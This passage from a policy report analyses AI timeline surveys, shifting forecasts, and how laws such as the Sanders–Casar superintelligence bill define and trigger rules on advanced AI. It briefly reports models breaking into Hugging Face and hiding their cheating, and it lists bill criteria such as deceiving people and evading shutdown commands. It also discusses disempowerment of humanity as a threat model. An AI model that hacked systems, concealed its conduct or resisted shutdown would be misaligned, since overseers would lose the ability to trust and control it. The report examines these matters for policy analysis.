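
According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and the way it asked the questions may contribute. Researchers in the occupation group first gave dates for several particular jobs, then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons or about AI researchers like themselves may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not. That would explain the direction of the gap but not which date better reflects what researchers believe, so it is better to quote 2042 and 2098 together.

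Both dates are estimates of when AI could do the work, not of when people will lose their jobs. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." A respondent who expects firms to take 40 years to reorganise around AI could still answer 2042.

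Summaries can lose these details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader who saw only this summary would think respondents had sensibly given a later date for a much harder milestone.

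Smaller choices in survey design and analysis also change the forecast dates. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which a milestone becomes 50% likely, and others for its probability by a given year. Answers to the second question have tended to imply later dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. For example, if three researchers give median dates of 2032, 2045 and 2110, the middle date is 2045 but the average is 2062.

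Who answered also matters. For the newest edition, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues. The respondents also answered before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, let alone GPT-6 Astra, so the 2042 forecast reflects fairly old opinions even though it was published recently.

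### What experts expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about the speed of progress separately. In its 2022 survey, it asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence already existed and to estimate what would follow.

| After high-level machine intelligence | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold | 20% | 80% |
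| Machines are vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The median researcher therefore expected a large acceleration eventually but thought a quick one unlikely. Respondents also assessed an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI did nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. That is higher than the 20% in the table, but the two answers may be compatible because the argument allows up to five years and starts from AI that already does nearly all the research. The answers also show that researchers who agree on a date for human-level AI can disagree about what happens next.

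*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews held in 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. The researchers agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can consider a risk urgent without thinking it probable, so this result doesn't show that 80% of researchers expect an intelligence explosion.

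Economic forecasts show how far people separate AI's capability from its economic effects. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a study led by Ezra Karger that asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI and growth. When participants assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, towards something like AGI, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year. Most participants could therefore accept a very capable AI without expecting growth near the 30% a year that economists call explosive.

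The Forecasting Research Institute's closest question to a singular transition uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. A level 10 rating for AI wouldn't indicate whether people would still be in charge. On average, experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. The total of 35% is noticeably higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. Some of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, but many experts seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

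Headlines often omit these distinctions. In November 2026, ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* presented AI Impacts' older date of 2047 as the year when AI "will take control". The article under the headline correctly explains that the survey mainly concerned technical capabilities and does not predict a takeover. It also mentions Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. Although the two dates are close, neither supports the other, because 2047 is the researchers' median for a level of capability and 2045 is one person's date for a transition.

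### Why forecasts move

A forecast can seem to move because the forecaster has changed their mind, because different people are answering, or because a reporter has compared forecasts of different things. The AI Futures Project's dates have seemed to move for all three reasons.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. The most likely year and the median often differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 18% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 49% to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029.

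In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group had delayed its timeline, and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". He had become somewhat more cautious, but part of the apparent delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median. By April, his median for an automated coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

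The AI Futures Project's August post shows how a simple calculation produces such a date. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. The doubling time is uncertain, and a modest change in it moves the forecast by half a year. If it were 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date would be about November 2027.

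In the same post, the forecasters admit that they had not been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Some of them had assumed that nobody would. From then on, all the forecasts assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong, because that assumption will not have held.

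The largest change came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Three months earlier, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then, even with their most aggressive model. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

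Comparing this with the automated-coder date from April would understate the change, because replacing all researchers is harder than replacing programmers. The like-for-like figure is Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher. It moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a comment of his that Zvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Many of the methods rely on recent data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is answering the same question with much the same evidence, so this is a real disagreement, though a small one.

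A large group's median forecast may shift simply because its membership has changed. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) therefore follows individuals who have made several forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded to its question about AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026. Their opinions changed slightly, with the experts' average on the Technological Richter Scale rising from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

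Past accuracy is a reason to adjust some forecasts, but only roughly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The Institute's own panel fits this pattern. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a preview of Claude Mythos had already reached 3.1 hours in May.

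A different group of forecasters did better in a survey that the AI Digest ran at the start of 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* All these checks cover a year or two of measurable progress. They are a good reason to expect benchmark results sooner than the median expert does, but they don't show how many years to take off a forecast for 2050.

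An otherwise good summary of a poll can also misstate the question. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the Institute's expert panel, first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But panelists had estimated what share of the panel would say the rapid scenario best matched events. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%. The Institute corrected the description after a reader pointed this out.

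### What the public expects

In surveys that put the same questions to both groups, the public expects less from AI than experts do. Portfolio reports that the public predicted slower progress than experts in 71% of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts. In its 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for when AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. The public's average on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25, against 8.06 for experts.

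The public is also less hopeful. In the same survey, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. The gap was much wider in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 and cited in Portfolio, where 17% of American adults and 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect.

The two organisations behind the 17% and 42% figures used different samples, and Pew let people answer that AI would be equally positive and negative. A poll with a neutral option like this will usually find fewer positive answers than one that pushes people to choose. The gap between the figures is therefore not good evidence of a sudden rise in public optimism. To measure a change, someone would have to repeat one of the surveys with the same wording.

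We also can't tell from these answers what people think about AGI or a singularity. Someone who expects AI to have a bad effect might be thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or children who stop learning to write, none of which requires AI to match people at everything. The public expects slower progress than experts do but is more pessimistic, so its pessimism probably doesn't come mainly from expecting superintelligence soon.

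The term used in a question might affect the answers. "Superintelligence" could sound more threatening than "advanced AI", and people may connect "singularity" with films or black holes. None of the public surveys above varied the term, so they can't show whether it changes what people expect. The closest comparison is between AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations, but the respondents were researchers, and the definition changed as well as the label.

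A proper test would give two randomly chosen groups the same definition under different names. With 1,000 people in each group and answers near 50%, a difference of about four or five percentage points would be more than chance would usually produce. A second test could keep the name and vary the definition. If the definition made little difference, people would probably be reacting to the name, and pollsters would have to be very careful about reporting what the public thinks of "AGI".

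Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, asking them separate questions and defining each term for them.

| Capability | Share who say it already exists |
|---|---|
| AGI (at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks) | 22.3% |
| Recursive self-improvement (with little human involvement) | 26.2% |
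| Superintelligence (far better than the best experts in many fields) | 5.9% |

The percentages amount to about 23, 27 and 6 people, so at least four of the researchers must think that AI can already improve itself in this way but is not yet AGI. The sample is so small that the first two figures have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which makes them a poor guide to what researchers in general believe. But the answers do show that respondents will distinguish between the ideas if they are asked about each one separately.

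### Support for slower development

Wanting AI development to slow down is a preference about policy, and people can hold it without believing that a singularity is coming. Campaigners and journalists sometimes quote people who want a slowdown as if they held that belief. Someone might want schools and courts to have time to adjust, even if they expect AI to improve at a steady rate for decades. Someone else might expect a singularity and want it sooner, as Kurzweil's admirers often do.

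AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In the newest edition of the survey, 34% chose a faster pace than today's, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. These answers don't measure how fast respondents think AI will improve.

The same researchers' main worries aren't about a singularity either. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information was a substantial or extreme concern and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Still, half of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or more. That question isn't specifically about a singularity, since people could also lose power permanently through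 a slow decline.

In the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, nearly four in ten (about 40 people) wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down, and 30.4% (about 31 people) found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Based on the published totals, the smaller group could fall entirely within the larger one or not overlap with it at all. To connect the two opinions, a pollster would have to report how the same individuals answered both questions.

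## How to read and write laws, contracts and pledges

A vague term does more damage in a law than in an opinion poll, because someone may lose a licence or go to prison over it. Somebody has to decide whether a law, contract or pledge applies to a particular system at a given time. The condition that makes it apply is its trigger, and most triggers in AI policy are one of four kinds.

| Trigger | Example | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check it |
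|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of capability | A ban on AI that outperforms people in most domains | Very capable systems, however developers built them | Narrow systems that are dangerous at one thing | Testers, if the rule states the tasks, comparison group and pass mark |
| Rate of progress | A duty to report when progress doubles in speed | Feedback in AI research, before any system reaches a set level | A dangerous system that arrives at the usual pace | The company, or auditors who can see its internal data |
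| Dangerous power or event | A ban on AI that helps people design biological weapons; a duty to report a break-in | Specific harms, from narrow and general systems alike | Dangers that nobody listed; event triggers also act only afterwards | Specialist testers for powers; victims and investigators for events |
| Stand-in | A limit on the computing power used in training | Large projects, before anyone tests the result | Capable models that developers train cheaply | Anyone with reliable records of chips and running time |

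A stand-in is something lawmakers regulate because they can measure it, although they care about something else. A bill Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Inspectors can easily see construction, but under the bill companies could still train the next model in existing data centres.

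A singular transition is a poor trigger for a law, because by the time anyone could confirm that people no longer lead, people might be unable to enforce it. Legislators who worry about such a transition therefore have to choose an earlier trigger, and their choice depends on which premises in the chain above they believe.

### One bill, several definitions

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reported that they had introduced it that day, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, called it "forthcoming". The bill reached the Senate on 23 September and the House a day later. Anyone who judged it by the first announcement had only a summary, and the wording later changed.

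*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, one based on a level of capability and the other on the power to disempower humanity. A system needs to meet only one. The later release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher level of capability. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard describe the introduced bill in much the same terms as the release. Other versions are looser, including those in Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and in a broadcast interview with Casar, transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*.

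| What makes a system a superintelligence | Where the wording appears | Does it cover GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| It can "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so | Sanders and Casar | Probably |
| It "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" | The sponsors' later release in Orlando Advocate | Arguable against the average adult, unproven against professionals |
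| It surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields | The Standard, on the House bill | The same |
| It exceeds human cognitive ability | Los Angeles Times | Unclear, because no range of tasks is given |
| It goes beyond people's ability to control it or turn it off | Casar, in Grabien | Not on the public evidence |

Two of the changes between the summary and the release matter a great deal: "match or exceed" became "exceeds", and "a broad range" became "most". Suppose a regulator lists 100 domains, and a system equals people in 45, beats them in 15 and falls short in the other 40. The system meets the summary's definition if 60 domains count as a broad range, but it fails the release's because it beats people in only 15 of the 100.

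The summary's definition is close to common definitions of AGI but looser than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires full marks in all ten of their domains. GPT-5 had full or nearly full marks in only three, but a prosecutor could still argue that those three contain a broad range of tasks. If a court used the same ten domains, the later wording would probably not cover GPT-5, since it had not even matched people in most of them.

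None of these versions specifies which people a system has to beat, and many claims about AGI have the same gap. The summary also covers a system that someone can "easily" modify to reach the required level. The ARC-AGI-3 results showed that a new harness can transform a model's score, so a model could fall under this clause because of a harness that an outside programmer builds. The later release omits the clause, which makes the definition easier to apply, but a developer could then avoid the definition by selling a model without the software that brings out its full ability.

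The second definition changed too. The summary includes systems that can disempower humanity by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but the release mentions only overthrowing it. Undermining a government could mean as little as an effective disinformation campaign. Overthrowing one requires much more, but nobody can safely test for it. A regulator would have to infer that ability from smaller tests, such as whether a system can break into networks, gather money and avoid shutdown. The law would need to state how much of this is enough to meet the definition.

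Casar's version on air is about another property, control. A fairly simple program that copies itself between computers might be impossible to turn off, while a system that outperforms every living scientist could still stop when someone cuts its power. If the sponsors worry most about loss of control, a test of whether operators can shut a system down would address that worry more directly than a comparison with human performance.

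### The precursor clause

The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, and reports that the ban covers owning or funding such systems as well as building or deploying them.

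This clause could matter sooner than the definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' release states that AI models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hide their cheating. If displaying one such trait is enough, the objection is sound, and the bill would ban some systems that nobody calls superintelligent, despite having "superintelligence" in its title.

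Supporters could reply that this is intended. A system that helps people make biological weapons is dangerous whatever its general ability, and a ban limited to superintelligence would not cover it. That is a good argument for a rule about dangerous capabilities, but such a rule needs its own threshold. Nearly any language model can deceive someone, so a ban on every system able to deceive would cover nearly all of them.

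"Modify its own functions" has the same problem. The phrase might cover a coding assistant that edits its own settings file. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary lists it as a warning sign, which suggests monitoring more than a ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, by which he meant models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That much narrower definition would exclude most present practice, since people still direct the work.

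Severe penalties make this vagueness harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could get up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. HK01 reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for ten years, and that the government could dissolve an offending company and seize its assets. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. An engineer could reasonably complain of not knowing whether "human cognitive performance" means the average adult's or the best physicist's.

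### A pause set off by computing power

The clearest part of the bill is its temporary pause, which uses training compute as a stand-in for how advanced a system is. The Standard reports that the bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one not already on the market. Afterwards, according to Stan, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

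An inspector can check whether a run reached 10^25 operations without defining intelligence. The inspector needs to know the number of chips, how heavily they were used and for how long. For example, 10,000 chips in a data centre, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would together reach 10^25 in about 29 days. A company could lie about these figures or split the work between sites, but the electricity bill would make a large run difficult to hide.

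The threshold is low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model that scores 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so it would count as advanced. Tom's Guide notes that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. However, if the ban on modifying covered systems has no exception for repairs, a company could keep selling a flawed model during the pause but could not legally fix it.

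The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and there are good reasons to move it in either direction. On the figures that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold. After two years, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to about a ninth of its original level to keep covering models of the same ability, or raise it about twentyfold to keep covering only the few largest projects. The law should state which aim the adjustment serves, because the two thresholds would by then differ by a factor of about 180.

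According to the latest reports after the November midterm elections, the bill was still in committee in both chambers. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors in the House, wants Democrats to make the pause and the ban a priority from their first day in control.

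*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that Democrats had won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to bring the bill to a vote, but short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster in the Senate and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would only encourage superintelligence.

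### Other texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, keeps its triggers more separate. CongressDocket, which summarises bills, reports that developers would have duties once they used more than 10^26 operations in training, ten times the figure in the Sanders–Casar bill. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would take only about a year and a half to grow from the lower threshold to the higher one. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. That gives developers more certainty than a yearly adjustment but makes an outdated threshold harder to fix.

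The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence separately. The definition requires long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance, so a system that answers questions brilliantly but can't work alone would not obviously qualify. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have officials prepare options for oversight, up to nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". This trigger is a forecast, which would be too uncertain to justify a prison sentence but is a reasonable basis for a plan, since a wrong forecast would waste only the planners' time. The penalty applies to the bill's more definite duties and, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, would be at least $1 million a day. The Senate sent the bill to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

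A duty to plan for AGI can also work even if the term is vague. The U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) would have required the defence secretary to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence by 1 April 2026. The defence authorization act for 2026 provides for a steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include AGI. Such a committee can study several definitions at once, and it can meet without anyone first deciding whether AGI exists.

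The European Union's AI Act uses the word "general" without requiring anything close to human ability. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Many models that no one would call an AGI qualify. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can present evidence against the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below that threshold.

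The EU and the American Sanders–Casar bill use the same threshold. In the EU, a developer above it has to test its model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whereas under the bill the developer has to stop. A crude proxy is easier to defend when crossing the threshold leads to a test, because the test can correct the proxy's mistakes.

Microsoft's original agreement with OpenAI excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI could therefore gain by declaring that it had AGI. In 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial standard, AI capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but it depends on sales as much as ability, so a narrow system might earn more than a very general one.

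OpenAI and Microsoft revised the arrangement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights would run until a fixed year whether or not AGI had arrived. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The panel took the decision away from the party that would benefit, and the dates limited how much depended on that decision, but the definition of AGI was no clearer. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI had arrived would not have been enough to trigger the AGI terms under either version.

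Open letters can set a much higher capability threshold, since nobody has to enforce them. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That is far above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar summary, and no current system comes close. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. This prohibition could end, unlike the permanent ban in the bill, but the conditions leave open who would measure the consensus. Someone could sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction, because the two would prohibit different systems.

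### Rules about speed

Some proposals address how fast AI improves rather than how capable it is. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow development but does not specify a speed.

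Representative George Whitesides and his colleagues responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI's ability to improve itself. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Both proposals fit the state of the evidence, because outsiders know little about how much AI speeds up AI research. Required disclosure would produce the measurements that any later limit on speed would need.

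In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. This order makes sense because companies can't keep an agreement about pace unless someone inside each company can check its pace. The proposal is to govern the rate of progress, and a reader could support it without believing that a singularity is near.

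Anthropic has also set itself a threshold for acceleration, a sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's recent speed-up includes values above and below a doubling, so it doesn't settle whether the pace has doubled. The AI Futures Project estimated that the speed-up from AI alone was less than a doubling. A rule based on the total pace might therefore already apply even if one based on AI's contribution does not.

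The word "sustained" also creates a problem, because a company has to wait to find out whether a faster pace will last. If its pace of progress has doubled and it waits six months to confirm this, it will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in a year. A shorter wait would catch a real acceleration sooner but produce more false alarms. One solution is to set two thresholds, a lower one that requires the company to report more often and a higher one that requires it to slow down.

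A law that limits only how fast AI capability grows would miss a company that reaches a dangerous level at a steady pace. If the law limits only the level, systems could go from well below the limit to well above it between two inspections, leaving regulators very little time to act. Legislators who fear a fast takeoff therefore have a reason to limit both.

### When "super intelligence" just means AI

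In his September speech to the United Nations, Trump said he had directed his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Roll Call quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The instruction makes federal documents harder to read, because one about "super intelligence" could be about a chatbot or a spam filter.

Two agreements from the following week have the term in their titles. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement with six technology companies about internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Companies can meet these commitments with the AI they have now, because none of them depends on a system reaching a superhuman level. The US government also announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue with China, which Beijing called the China–U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement. The different names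 are good evidence that the American title identifies a subject for discussion and does not set a threshold.

A reader who finds "superintelligence" in a government text from after September 2026 should look for a definition before drawing conclusions from the title. If there is none, the safest reading is that the word means AI. That reading could also be mistaken. A future treaty that did limit superintelligence could lose much of its force if one side claimed that the word had only ever meant AI.

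### Legislate for a transition now, or for harms as they appear?

Supporters of early legislation argue that some harms can't be undone. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in support of the Sanders–Casar bill that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. If a transition took control away from people, a law passed afterwards would be useless. Endorsements like his show that some people close to the technology take the risk seriously, but not that this bill's definitions would work.

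Lawmaking is so slow that a law written only for current AI may be out of date before it applies, which is a second reason to start early. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. If METR's time horizons doubled every 131 days for that long, they would grow more than 500-fold. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them after the technology changed.

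One argument against a ban is that nobody can yet describe what it would ban. One bill's definition went through five versions within a month, which is some evidence for that. An overly broad ban could also stop useful systems, and Casar himself hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs. The Standard reports that critics fear a slowdown would make the United States less competitive, and that an executive order from Trump rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but its pause would start without them.

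Others think the whole subject is a distraction. Axios reports the view that predictions of doom are another form of hype for the AI industry, and that society should focus on the technology's effects at a human scale. Kapoor and Narayanan's account of slow diffusion supports rules about how hospitals, employers and banks use AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act is a small step in this direction. According to Common Dreams, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that deploy AI agents.

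An advantage of rules about observed harms is that investigators can establish what happened. The break-in at Hugging Face was a crime against a real company, and a duty to report such incidents would have applied whether or not the models involved were an AGI. According to Lau and colleagues, a group of business leaders called the Leadership Now Project has proposed compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The first two work well for harms that people can repair or pay for, and the third is meant for harms that they can't.

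The two approaches compete for legislators' time, but they don't contradict each other. It is more useful to compare how much harm each rule would do if its assumption turned out to be wrong. If no transition ever comes, incident reports and audits will still have been useful, and a plan for superintelligence will have wasted some officials' time. A permanent ban could do much more harm, so it needs stronger evidence and a sharper definition. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that takes superintelligence seriously, praised Sanders and Casar for sharing its concern but asked for "a more measured approach". On the present evidence, such an approach seems right for the ban but too cautious for disclosure, which imposes little burden and would help to settle the argument.

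### A drafting checklist

1. Name the trigger, and state whether it is a level, a rate, a dangerous power, an event or a stand-in.
2. For a level, list the tasks, the people to compare the system with and the pass mark. Decide whether equalling those people is enough.
3. State whether the rule applies to the model alone or to the model with any tools and software that others could add.
4. For a rate, name the measure, the starting pace and the period over which someone will measure it. Decide whether speed-ups from extra chips and staff count.
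5. For a stand-in, write down what it stands for, and let evidence about that override the number.
6. Choose someone to make the decision who neither gains nor loses by it, and give them access to the data they need.
7. Make the consequence fit the certainty of the trigger. A forecast can justify a plan and a rough number can justify a test, but a prison sentence needs a definition that an engineer can apply in advance.
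8. Set a date or a condition for changing or ending the rule, and allow safety repairs while it is in force.
9. Try the wording on three real systems, one that it should cover, one that it shouldn't and one that is hard to call. If the drafters disagree about the first two, they should rewrite it.
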